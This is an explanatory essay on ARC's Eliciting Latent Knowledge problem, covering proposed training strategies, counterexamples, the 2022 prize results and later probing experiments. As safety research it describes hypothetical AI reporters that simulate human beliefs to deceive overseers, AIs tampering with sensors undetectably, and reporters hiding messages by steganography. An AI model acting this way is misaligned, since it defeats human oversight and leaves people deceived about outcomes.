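The breaker changes the order of events. The robber now tampers with the camera first, so well that no human will ever notice, and will take the diamond only if they can do it undetected. At the moment of tampering, the predictor hasn't yet determined whether the diamond will disappear, but it is already clear that people will think the diamond is safe.

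A reporter that is penalized for every step could save steps by stopping as soon as it finds either an argument that the diamond is in the room or an argument that people will believe it is. In this case it finds the argument about belief first and reports that the diamond is safe. If the same shortcut ever saves time during training, training could produce a reporter that uses it.

### Penalising reporters that work with many predictors

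A direct translator is like a dictionary for one particular predictor. It might tell whether the diamond is in the room by checking whether node 38 equals node 187. If someone rearranged the predictor's nodes, the translator's answers would be nonsense. A human simulator, however, would still work with any predictor that represented the videos in the same way. The builder could therefore penalise a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors it works well with, where "works well" roughly means that its answers look plausible to a human who sees the forecasts.

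This penalty has a less arbitrary justification. Someone who already knows the human model can also learn a lot about the predictor from a description of how the two are related. The direct translator's parameters could therefore help describe the predictor as well as translate, and describing the predictor and translator together might take little more than describing the predictor alone.

The breaker can make a human simulator work with only one predictor by having it check a few details of the predictor before each answer and output nonsense if they don't match. The simulator then gets the best possible score, and the checks take very little time. But it has to memorise those details, which could make it more complex than the direct translator.

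For that to take few resources, the breaker needs a predictor with a short description. The predictor also needs a huge number of nodes to defeat the penalties on complexity and time. A low-level model of physics could have both, because it contains many atoms that all obey the same simple laws. If a builder uses several penalties together, the breaker must find a single case like this that defeats all of them.

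The physics case also has a weak point. A good predictor needs a model of how atoms are likely to be arranged at the start, as well as how they behave. Some of those arrangements are people, so the description of the starting conditions has to include all the predictor's information about human psychology, which makes it long. Christiano and colleagues don't expect this to make the strategy work, but they say the question isn't completely settled.

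### Penalising inconsistent answers

The remaining penalty compares answers across many situations. If two sets of actions are nearly identical, but the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where a person could see it, the reporter is probably a human simulator.

Patterns in the answers can also reveal it. Suppose a thief will take the diamond unless the vault stops them. The vault has a 1% chance of stopping them, and a 1% chance of tampering with its sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. Some plans include a step that looks innocent, such as repeatedly accessing one memory location, but helps corrupt the camera. This step raises the chance of tampering to 49%, and the predictor's estimate reflects that. People can notice the step but don't understand it, so they still put the chance at 1%.

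When a plan includes the step, the diamond looks safe in about half of the predictor's forecasts. The human simulator explains each of these forecasts as a person would, and treats tampering and a successful defence as equally likely. Overall it gives each a probability of 25%, with almost no chance of both, whereas both would happen about 6% of the time if they were independent. The direct translator gives tampering 49% and a successful defence 1%, and in this simple case treats them as independent. The builder can therefore penalise the strong negative correlation that the human simulator produces.

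A bad reporter would now have to give consistent answers across many situations without knowing which ones the builder will compare. Christiano and colleagues relate this to a result in complexity theory. Someone who questions two provers separately can check many more claims than someone who questions one, because the two can't coordinate their answers. They hope honesty could similarly become the easiest way for a reporter to stay consistent.

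The breaker responds with a reporter that starts with the human simulator's conclusions, looks for correlations that would seem suspicious, and adjusts its answers to hide them. To do this, it has to determine whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond will look safe. Using the full predictor for this could take too much computation. But there might be an intermediate model only twice the size of the human one, whereas the predictor is $10^{12}$ times the size of the human one. The reporter could run the intermediate model many times and still use less computation than the direct translator.

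Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise the consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth. They are less sure that cheating will always take little computation. They call their argument "very far from watertight" and think that some check may well give the direct translator a large advantage. So the consistency penalty is ruled out less firmly than the human operator strategy. The builder still hasn't won, because nobody has shown how to construct such a check.

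### Ideas without a clear counterexample

Christiano and colleagues also describe three more complicated ideas for which they have no clear counterexample. These are less concrete than the eight strategies, so the breaker has less to attack.

One idea is to combine the penalties with imitative generalization. Strong enough penalties might force even a bad reporter to use direct translation internally, mixed with shortcuts like stopping early. People could use imitative generalization to learn the translation and the shortcuts as separate pieces, then remove the shortcuts to get honest answers. Christiano and colleagues think it is plausible, but less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for this to work.

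Another idea is to make the direct translator shorter by having a search fill in part of it. If the predictor reasons about quarks, the reporter might specify only that diamond is a rare arrangement of them that is hard and sparkly and occurs in the earth's mantle. The search would then look for an arrangement that fits everything else people know about diamonds. This could help when the predictor is simple but translation is complicated, which is the case where penalizing reporters for working with many predictors failed. But it is hard to define what the search may consider without letting it find the human simulator.

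The idea Christiano and colleagues were most excited about is to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to still be there after eleven. If one neuron represents the diamond at ten minutes and another represents it at eleven, a strong connection between them could explain why the direct translator's answers fit that expectation. The human simulator's answers would fit because the simulator searches for stories that people find consistent. A training method that could tell these explanations apart might be very hard to fool, but Christiano and colleagues admit they can't yet say what counts as a "reason" or how training would use one.

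## Has any proposal passed?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not appear to have announced that any proposal passed. Its report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) included three ideas without a clear counterexample, but they were too vague to count as successes. Soon after publishing the report, ARC invited others to submit proposals and offered prize money.

### The ELK prize

In *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 for specifying a training strategy that handled every counterexample it had described so far. The top prize of $50,000 was for a strategy that ARC hadn't considered and that either seemed promising enough or needed a new idea to break. ARC would pay something in between for promising ideas it already knew, and for new counterexamples. All awards were at its discretion, and it warned that the rules of the game weren't fully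 precise.

The contest could also become harder while it was running. If several entries shared an idea, ARC might publish the idea with a counterexample that later entries also had to handle. ARC had already paid four people between $1,000 and $5,000 for earlier proposals and added the counterexamples to its list.

That list contained nine features of a difficult test case. "People" here means people with as much help from AI assistants as the training budget allows.

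1. Translating from the predictor's Bayes net to the human one can be arbitrarily complex.
2. The human net is simpler than the predictor's, by as wide a gap as the breaker likes.
3. The predictor's net is so large, and each human concept depends on so much of it, that translation can take any amount of computation.
4. The human simulator can do good enough inference cheaply, and people can't think of questions that would make this hard.
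5. The predictor sometimes works out what people will believe before it works out what is true.
6. The predictor's net has a short description, which is simpler than the human net.
7. Some plans involve tampering that the predictor foresees but that looks innocent to people.
8. After the tampering, there may be no action that would reveal it, because a convincing simulation has replaced the camera feed and the controls.
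9. Undetectable tampering may have nothing recognisable in common with detectable tampering, and its early steps may be useless for the detectable kind.

A strategy had to work in a situation with all nine features, unless the entrant could argue that some were impossible or inconsistent with each other. The fourth feature still allowed for the clever dataset that might make the penalty on computation time work.

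Handling a finite list is easier than satisfying the exhaustion rule, which requires the set of known failure stories, $F_t(p)$, to be empty after a hard search. If $C$ is the set of counterexamples on ARC's list, a prize required only that

$$F_t(p) \cap C = \varnothing.$$

ARC told entrants to its ELK contest that they didn't need to solve the problem in the worst case. A proposal could win a prize even if ARC could break it, as long as breaking it took something new. Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest was mostly a way to find researchers whom ARC might hire.

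### The results

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each. The awards totaled $274,000 including the honorable mentions, and the 32 prizes averaged about $7,800. Nobody won $50,000. The center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022) lists the awards for the first 30 proposals, including $20,000 for Sam Marks. Karnofsky would have won $15,000, but his seat on the board made him ineligible.

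Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC said it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. The entrants had generally read the same report and list of counterexamples, which probably led them to think along similar lines, so the convergence may not show that ARC had already found most of the obvious ideas.

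The awards are also only a rough guide to which ideas were best. ARC said it made many "fuzzy judgment calls" and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It added that some interesting ideas won nothing because they didn't meet the condition for a prize.

### Rewarding informative answers

ARC grouped about 90% of the entries into families and gave a counterexample to each. One family would reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the human simulator's answers can't vary when the video looks the same. But a bad reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick among the stories a person would find consistent with the video, so its answers vary without being true. ARC had already listed the features this needs, so the best of these proposals got honorable mentions.

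ARC lists more prizewinners for another version, which rewards a reporter if its answers help a second AI with a task, usually guessing the predictor's internal activations. Random answers wouldn't help much if the second AI has limited computing power, but the reporter could hide a message in its answers (steganography), either through its choice of words or through its answers to questions that people can't answer. Twenty yes-or-no questions have $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible sets of answers, and the reporter could give each set a different meaning. Honest answers would usually carry less information because some sets are much more likely than others.

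Proposals that this defeated also got only honorable mentions, because ARC thought such channels were essentially always available. To win a prize, an entrant had to make them harder to use, for example by removing differences in wording and checking that the answers were consistent. ARC's counterexample to these stronger versions was a reporter that encodes its message by choosing which consistent world to describe. It could, for instance, vary its answers about the dark side of the moon, which has no bearing on the vault. The builder can ban irrelevant questions, but if tampering is possible, the video also leaves many relevant details open. ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could always feasibly encode information this way. It called assuming so a "substantive additional pessimistic assumption", which is why these proposals won prizes.

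### Recognising the human simulator

Other entrants tried to detect the human simulator by what it contains. It has to model how people think, so its activations should help another model predict human behaviour, and the builder could penalise reporters whose activations do. The breaker responds with a simulator scrambled so that nobody can reuse its parts. ARC's extreme example was indistinguishability obfuscation, a proposed cryptographic technique that would let people run a program without being able to adapt it for anything else.

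One entrant objected that obfuscation takes an absurd amount of computation, citing an estimate of $10^{27}$ years to scramble a circuit that multiplies two-bit numbers. ARC replied that scrambling should increase the computation by only a constant factor, and that the breaker can make the direct translator's computation exceed the simulator's by any factor. Simpler scrambling would also be enough to defeat the proposals people had submitted.

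Marks is the only prizewinner ARC lists for a proposal based on continuity. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until the screen goes up between two frames on the tenth. The direct translator's answers are almost the same for the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator's answer is that the diamond is gone in the first nine attempts and safe in the tenth. The builder could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes only slightly.

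The breaker's predictor stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" changes the predictor's state only slightly but greatly changes what that state describes. The direct translator's answers therefore jump, while a human simulator's can be smoother. The builder might require the predictor to represent the world more continuously, but the world can change abruptly. For example, a slightly different push can send a ball somewhere very different a few seconds later. ARC had seen no definition of continuity that reliably favoured the direct translator.

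### Limiting what the reporter can see

Several entrants tried to improve on the penalty for using the final video by limiting how many of the predictor's activations a reporter could use. If the reporter selects activations as it runs, the earlier counterexample still works, because predicting what people will believe may take fewer activations than reporting the truth. If the builder fixes the selection in advance, even an honest reporter may lack the activations it needs, because the predictor might store a fact in a different place each time. Giving reporters random selections fails if human simulation needs far fewer activations than translation, since almost any selection that allows translation will also allow simulation.

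Another proposal compresses the predictor's state, keeping what the reporter needs to answer questions and discarding what would reveal the video. But the most efficient compression might use a human simulator to work out which situations a person would consider likely, then give those the shortest codes. It would discard everything that means nothing to people, including the evidence of tampering. The simplest form of this compression lists every possible world, and ARC said it wasn't clear that a version requiring little enough computation exists.

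In Demski's entry, people ask the reporter what would follow if one of its answers were different. The training procedure makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that produces the new answer, then reruns the later computation. People judge whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. In ARC's counterexample, the reporter monitors one small part of the predictor and treats any interference there as a coded instruction. The training procedure changes that part because doing so is the easiest way to change the answer. The reporter decodes the instruction and gives whatever answers a person would give in the imagined situation, so it passes every check.

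### Starting small and other ideas

Another approach is to train a series of predictors, each slightly more powerful than the last, with a reporter for each. Direct translation may be simplest for the weakest predictor, and at each later step, slightly adjusting an honest reporter might be easier than switching to a human simulator. ARC compared this to a common view among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will tend to stay honest.

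The breaker replies that a predictor may develop a completely new model of the world. In the Game of Life, it might start by tracking objects and then add a model that tracks individual cells. Even if the new model barely affects the forecast at first, an honest reporter needs a whole new translator for it, and adding a human simulator could be easier. The reporter might then be honest about only some of the predictor's knowledge.

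A related idea tries to make honesty useful to the predictor by letting it hand work to an AI that reasons in the human Bayes net. That AI's work would seem to be worthless if the reporter described the vault falsely. But the reporter could describe an imaginary computer in the corner of the room, running a calculation that the predictor needs and whose output determines what happens next. The other AI would then do the calculation, even though its picture of the vault had almost nothing to do with the real one.

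ARC dealt with the remaining ideas more briefly:

- Train on the judgments of increasingly careful people, and hope that the reporter extrapolates to the truth. It might learn to imitate someone more careful than any of them who still misses some tampering.
- Train in simulations where the right answers are known. Building simulations close enough to reality is prohibitively difficult, and honesty in a simulation might not carry over to the real world.
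- Hide parts of the input. A human simulator can make its best guess about what is missing.
- Train many reporters and keep those that agree. This helps only if some of them are already honest, and human simulators may agree with each other more often.

Entrants also suggested more AI assistance and better sensors, which ARC had already addressed.

At least one verdict remained in dispute. An entrant with an honorable mention argued that nobody had found a counterexample to one of their proposals, which trains a model to generate the predictor's state $z$ from a question $Q$ and an answer $A$. To answer a new question, the system looks for the answer that best explains the actual state:

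$$P(A \mid Q, z) \propto P(A \mid Q)\, P(z \mid Q, A)$$

Given the answer "a diamond", an honest model can generate a diamond. A model of human beliefs also has to consider other situations in which a person would give that answer, such as when a picture of a diamond is in front of the camera, so a penalty on computation should favor the honest model. ARC's reviewer agreed that this proposal looked more promising than those that steganography could defeat. The reviewer suggested a counterexample in which the model predicts people's beliefs before it predicts the truth, but said it wasn't yet a formal description. The entrant wasn't persuaded and asked for pseudocode.

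This is not a pass, because the reviewer still expected the counterexample to work. But it was a less clear defeat than the stolen diamond counterexample was for the baseline strategy.

### How the forecasts turned out

Christiano and colleagues were optimistic in December 2021 that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why ELK was hard. They didn't all agree on the odds, so the report gives Christiano's own. Together with his earlier estimate for alignment as a whole, his forecasts were:

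| Forecast | Probability | Deadline | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story | 25–50% | None | No success announced |
| Worst-case ELK is solvable | About 50% | None | Unresolved |
| Major progress on ELK that qualitatively changes the picture | 25% | One year | Debatable |

After the contest, one ARC researcher said the team had mostly ruled out a "simple trick" but hadn't found anything like a core obstruction. An estimate from the team at the time put the chance of a full worst-case solution at perhaps one in three.

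The best candidate for major progress is the paper on formalising the presumption of independence, which followed the prize results on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) blog. ARC called this formalisation an open problem central to its approach to ELK. The paper changed what ARC worked on, so a generous judge might count it as major progress. A strict judge would not, because it provided neither a solution to ELK nor a hard case that explained why there wasn't one. Either judgment is compatible with a forecast of 25%.

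The forecasts without a deadline are harder to grade. Failing to find a solution is some evidence that none exists, but how much depends on how likely the search was to find one. Let $p$ be the original probability that ELK is solvable, and $d$ the chance that people would have found a solution by now if it is. Then

$$P(\text{solvable} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

If a search had a 50% chance of finding an existing solution and found none, Christiano's 50% estimate would fall to 33%. If the search had only a 20% chance, the estimate would fall to 44%. The 20% figure may be closer, because ARC spent much of the time since 2022 on other technical problems instead of playing more rounds of the game.

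### The position in 2026

During the contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described ELK as unsolved in the worst case, and it doesn't appear to have said otherwise since. In 2025, its recruitment page *Researcher (expression of interest)* still referred applicants to the ELK report for ARC's high-level agenda, and said that ARC was "trying to design" training objectives that encourage systems to report their beliefs honestly.

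Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. On his personal website, he describes ARC as developing "methods for white-box analysis of neural networks", that is, studying their internal workings as well as their behaviour. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he says its plan is now to find mechanistic explanations of how networks behave and use them to train better ones. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. This estimate has a deadline and concerns a different goal from his 50% for ELK, so it isn't a revision of that figure.

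Christiano doesn't mention ELK by name in that post or claim that any proposal has survived the search for failure stories. ARC also doesn't appear to have announced a hard case that would meet the second victory condition. If the new plan fails, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

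## Were the counterexamples realistic?

ARC's counterexamples include thieves who leave no trace, predictors with trillions of nodes, and reporters that describe computers that don't exist. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an explainer for general readers, says that many of these objections will seem speculative or bizarre, and that ARC admits this. ARC's rules don't require a counterexample to be likely, but realism matters to anyone deciding whether to use a rejected method, because a proposal that fails only in very strange situations might work well in practice.

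### Does anything reason like a Bayes net?

Under the worst-case rule, the builder can't win by objecting that no real network is a tidy Bayes net. ARC expects a real model to mix simple heuristics, deduction, separate models for separate situations, and algorithms nobody has thought of. But Christiano and colleagues give reasons to think that we can learn something about messy models from the Bayes net case.

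They think a realistic predictor would probably use something like Bayes net inference for part of its reasoning, so a solution would have to handle that part too. They find it odd that a reporter could work for realistic predictors but fail for this simple one, where it is easy to describe what an honest reporter would do. They tried other simple predictors, including ones that deduce their conclusions from axioms, and found that similar counterexamples applied.

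The first of these reasons seems the strongest. The second is weaker, because a method might rely on structure that real networks have and the idealised net lacks, such as a tendency to store important facts in an easily readable form.

Christiano and colleagues concede that messiness could change the scale at which a method breaks. As a caricature, they imagine a method that works on a Bayes net with up to $10^9$ parameters. It might keep working on a messy AI with up to $10^{12}$, because most of the messy AI's parameters don't belong to a single model in which inference happens. That thousandfold difference wouldn't satisfy ARC, which wants methods that work at any scale, but it could matter a lot to someone who needs a method to last for a few more generations of models.

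The humans in the test case also reason with a Bayes net, and one reader complained that the ELK report defends this assumption for AI but hardly at all for people. ARC's researchers replied that they don't think people reason this way, but that the worst-case argument applies to people as well. When the reader asked whether this meant the Bayes net wasn't the worst case, ARC agreed that it might not be. If a strategy handles people who use Bayes nets, the breaker can respond with a case in which people think differently, and the builder can use things that real people do and the nets leave out, such as running experiments.

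ARC had taken this line before the report, in the post *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. The post models a person as having a set of possible histories of the world, a probability for each, and a rule for what they would observe in each. It says that human cognition doesn't really work like this, but that the same difficulty would exist in more realistic settings.

Another reader doubted that gradient descent could learn a Bayes net, since choosing which nodes to connect is a combinatorial problem and gradient descent makes small continuous adjustments. ARC replied that nobody would be training an explicit Bayes net; the test case concerns what an ordinary, opaque network might be doing inside. That answers the technical point but leaves open how often ordinary training produces a network that works like a Bayes net.

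### Sensors that nobody has built

The dispute over sensors is about whether the counterexample is physically realistic. The simplest proposal was to install a second set of sensors, keep their readings out of the AI's training targets, and show them to the people labelling the data. In the Alignment Research Center's reply, Christiano argues that a human simulator could predict those readings too. The AI might notice the sensors or infer their likely locations from the owner's past behaviour. If unsure, it could guess what a sensor would show and imagine a person seeing that.

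Predicting hypothetical sensors was meant to avoid this problem, because the AI can't look for sensors that don't exist. Christiano's first objection, which doesn't involve tiny machines, is that all the training examples come from real sensors. When the model gets a description of a sensor it knows isn't there, it may conclude that something odd has happened to the dataset and predict what would follow from that. He thinks this could be the most natural behaviour for a model that understands the world well.

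After the story of tiny machines that fake every reading, Christiano gives a version he considers more realistic, in which the AI searches for sensors and tampers with any it finds. If the hypothetical sensor had existed, the AI would have found and tampered with it, so the tampered reading is what the sensor "would have shown". The model could then answer the question correctly and still leave people deceived.

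One of the contest's award-winners published a rebuttal proposing that a separate AI write step-by-step instructions for building each sensor. The predictor would then forecast what would happen if someone followed them, so the forecast would never depend on a sensor appearing by magic. People could test the designs beforehand in situations they understood. The entrant also argued that the space of possible sensors is large but finite, because sensors vary along a limited number of dimensions, such as wavelength, signal strength and the spacing of detectors. Some "sensors" could include an intervention, such as having an innocent bystander walk into the diamond room while a camera records whether anything happens to them.

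In this scheme, another AI chooses the sensors whose readings are most likely to make people reject the plan, and explains the readings in fewer than five pages so a committee can check the logic. The entrant couldn't think of a case where tiny machines would escape every tiny sensor before they were all active, and asked for a specific example.

This answers the first objection fairly well and makes the tiny machines less plausible, but it is weaker against the more realistic version. If the predictor can forecast the construction of a sensor, it can also forecast the AI finding that sensor. The rebuttal then works only if some sensor records the tampering before the AI reaches it, and neither side showed which would happen first. Under ARC's rules, that uncertainty counts against the builder, though an engineer might reasonably see it as a reason to build and test the scheme.

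Other proposals looked for evidence of tampering afterwards. An AI could suggest an experiment to reveal whether anyone had tampered with the vault, but the experiment might itself tamper with it, which would make any vault look suspicious. People could try to allow for this by measuring the fewest steps needed to expose a problem. Christiano's counterexample is an AI that spends $10N+100$ steps tampering so that undoing the work, and so exposing it, takes $N$ steps. Tampering that took 200 steps can be exposed in 10, but tampering that took 2,100 steps needs 200 to expose, as many as the shorter attempt took to carry out. A vault that the AI had tampered with very thoroughly could therefore look safer than one it had never touched.

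The last idea was to compare covert tampering with similar actions that tamper visibly. Perhaps the AI has to specify what the doctored camera will show, and a slightly different specification would make the camera show something absurd. Christiano imagines an AI that first installs a device to cut its own power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Changing any of those actions shuts the AI down before it tampers, so there is no visible tampering to compare. He again adds a less extreme example, in which the environment is chaotic and a change at step 17 might alter what is possible at step 140, so covert and visible tampering would need different preparations from the start.

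The extreme stories help show how a proposal could fail, but the argument depends mostly on the milder ones, so a critic who proves that the tiny machines are impossible still has to address the story in which an AI looks for cameras.

### Would an AI use human concepts?

The ontology mismatch is easy to misread as a claim that the AI has no concept of a diamond. ARC assumes the opposite. In its test cases there is a correct translation between the two ways of thinking, and a capable AI could find it fairly easily if training gave it a reason to. A physicist who thinks in terms of quantum fields can still tell you whether there is a chair in the room. ARC's worry is that training might reward simulating people instead. (Christiano and colleagues admit in a footnote that they can't say precisely what the translation should do, or why we should expect one to exist.)

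The dispute is mostly about how long the translation is and how much computation it takes. If AI concepts resemble human ones, the direct translator is short, and a complexity penalty has a good chance of selecting it.

Christiano and colleagues doubt that a clean mismatch between atoms and solid objects will happen. If it did, they think science might well keep up with gradient descent, and suitable penalties might pick out the translation between the two fairly easily. A mismatch could also run the other way, with an AI making long-term forecasts from alien principles of sociology that never refer to what individual people want or believe. In the messy mismatches they fear most, a model's beliefs might be inseparable from its habits of thought, or it might use a tangle of correlations with no hierarchy. They point out that large language models contained some structures people could recognise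 and many they couldn't. They find it plausible that AIs will use familiar concepts, but think this optimism may reflect a lack of imagination.

The main optimistic view is the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. *Abstractions are not Natural*, which argues against the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that some compact summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that many kinds of minds should converge on them. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) expects most human concepts to translate faithfully into a strong AI's own terms without the translation becoming extremely long. He gives about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right that AI concepts will be alien where it matters, and thinks a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable in that case.

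One respondent to his post expects an AI to share some human concepts about the natural world, such as electrons, but to diverge more on concepts about actions. The biggest differences would be in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own mind. For example, an AI for which nothing takes effort might have no equivalent of "easy to understand". The respondent considers human values and corrigibility heavily reflective.

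Whether a diamond is in a room isn't a reflective question, so a pessimist about alien concepts could still be fairly optimistic about translation here. That makes ARC's central example look less realistic than the pessimist's overall view would suggest. ARC could still appeal to the messy mismatches, since a model could predict diamonds perfectly well without storing them in any form people would recognise.

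#### When translation is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one mind can be sure that its concept translates into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables. Each person's hidden variable must account for everything the observables have in common, so that once you know it, $X_1$ tells you nothing more about $X_2$. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation. Alice can guarantee that her variable $\Lambda$ is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's may be, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy:

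$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

This means you could work out $\Lambda$ from either observable alone. For example, you can measure the temperature of a gas in equilibrium in any large enough chunk, and that temperature accounts for what the chunks have in common.

Bob's variable has to account for everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share. Alice can recover her variable from either observable, so it is part of what the two share, and Bob's variable must determine it. Conversely, Bob could choose either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his hidden variable. Both choices determine Alice's variable only if she can recover it from each observable.

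Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version for conditions that hold only approximately, which a real application would need. But the approximation error is averaged over situations, and ELK is about the exceptions. Suppose each observable taken alone shows a safe diamond, but one time in a thousand the diamond is a perfect fake. The remaining uncertainty about whether it is real is roughly 0.011 bits, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss, so redundancy very nearly holds. Bob's variable could then track the real diamond almost all the time and carry no useful information about the fakes. The assumption that both parties make the same predictions is also hard to maintain for the vault, because the predictor's advantage is that it has information people lack.

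The theorem therefore supports the view that ordinary concepts translate in ordinary conditions. It doesn't rule out ARC's counterexample, which involves conditions where the evidence available to people is no longer enough to determine what is true.

#### Evidence from comparing networks

Wentworth and Lorell think convergence is largely the default in practice. Babies learn words from a few examples, which suggests they already have most of the relevant concepts. Neural networks appear to contain many human-interpretable concepts, and researchers can sometimes merge parts of different networks successfully. Wentworth and Lorell also cite 2024 work by Huh and colleagues on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

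That last piece of evidence now looks weaker. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks have more dimensions that can match by chance. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that the inputs to the two networks no longer corresponded, recorded the scores that chance alone produced, and counted only similarity above that level.

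They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. It reduced the correlation between the language model's capability and a standard measure of overall similarity (linear centred kernel alignment) from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between capability and a measure of shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. This measure finds the ten inputs that each model places closest to a given input and counts how many appear on both lists. With 1,024 inputs, chance would produce an overlap of only about 1%. More capable models were increasingly alike in which inputs they placed close together, but not in how far apart they placed them.

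Later work disputes what even this evidence shows. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that such comparisons change two things at once: whether they look at local or global structure, and whether they compare which inputs are related or the numerical distances between them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks the possible criteria by strength, with the claim of full convergence at the top and the neighbour evidence near the bottom.

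None of this compares a network with a person, and finding that two networks treat the same inputs as neighbours doesn't provide a way to translate between their representations. The networks were also mostly models of images and text, whereas the SmartVault's predictor forecasts the results of actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in such models as largely unexplored.

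*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic problem that two models can have similar internal structures without representing the same thing. It connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. If a state occurs both when there is a diamond and when there is a good enough fake, it is unclear whether the state represents "diamond" or "diamond or good fake". This is almost the whole question for ELK, because two networks could agree perfectly about the second concept and neither would help the vault's owner find out whether the diamond is real.

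There is also an argument that the direct translator is short however alien the AI's concepts are. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* credits it to Collin Burns, who works on finding truth inside language models. Suppose we had a list of correct answers to questions beyond human ability, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. If the list were enough to tell "what is true" from "what people think is true" inside a given model, picking out the truth would take no more extra information than the list contains. Thirty yes-or-no answers could in principle separate about a billion candidates. This is a good reason to doubt that specifying the translator must take a huge number of bits. But nobody has the list, and a short specification might still take an enormous amount of computation to use.

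### Experiments on trained models

Researchers can also look for knowledge inside models that already exist. In the easiest case, a single neuron would represent whether the diamond was in the room, and people could just read it. Christiano and colleagues worry that the neuron might instead represent whether a human would think the diamond was there. They suggest checking how the neuron relates to others, but expect this check to get harder as translation becomes more complicated, because a reporter could then invent the structure people were looking for.

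Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to find truth without using any labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They gave a model a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, and trained a small probe on the model's internal activations to minimise

$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to one, and the second penalizes it for assigning 50% to everything. Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, the probe was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly. It also stayed accurate when the prompts encouraged wrong answers. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later built on this method in its ELK project.

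The result shows that models can hold usable information about the truth that differs from what they output, but not that the probe would avoid a human simulator. Suppose the diamond is gone but everybody would believe it is safe. An honest probe might assign 0.01 to "the diamond is safe" and 0.99 to its negation, and a probe for human belief would assign the reverse. Both get the same loss, 0.0001.

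In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues separated models' knowledge from their output by training them to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then used probes to look for the right answer in the activations. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the questions were harder than those used to train it. Training a probe on easier questions and applying it to harder ones is close to the baseline strategy, and it mostly worked. But the researchers knew the answers to the hard questions, while ARC's counterexample needs facts that no labeller knows. The models had also learned the truth alongside Bob's errors.

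Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues tested a situation closer to the vault example in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They built four text datasets in which several measurements indicate whether an event happened. When all the measurements are positive, the task is to determine whether the event happened or someone tampered with the measurements. Their methods beat simple baselines on most datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

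In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a strong model copies the errors of a weak supervisor. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. With an extra loss term that encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers, it performed close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks, so it was not simply simulating its supervisor. The researchers cautioned that future models may imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated those of a much smaller model. ARC's human simulator depends on that kind of imitation.

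More recently, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked for deception directly by training simple probes on a Llama model's activations (*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, 2025). Their probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses in the test settings, with the threshold set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations. They still judged this too weak for a robust defence.

Together, these experiments make it more likely that simple methods can recover much of what current models know, which should matter to a developer choosing safeguards. The results matter much less under ARC's rules, because a breaker needs only one plausible predictor for which the methods fail, and success on existing networks doesn't make such a predictor implausible. To make it implausible, an experiment would have to support some general reason why training can't produce it.

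Experiments could address the worry more directly than these do. If ARC's counterexamples are realistic, the human simulator should gain an advantage as the predictor grows and its concepts move away from ours. Researchers could hide facts from the labellers, train reporters on increasingly large predictors, and check whether the reporters' answers start to match what the labellers would believe. Christiano and colleagues hoped their theory would show people what to measure before a method fails.

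## Does judging by plausibility make the test open-ended?

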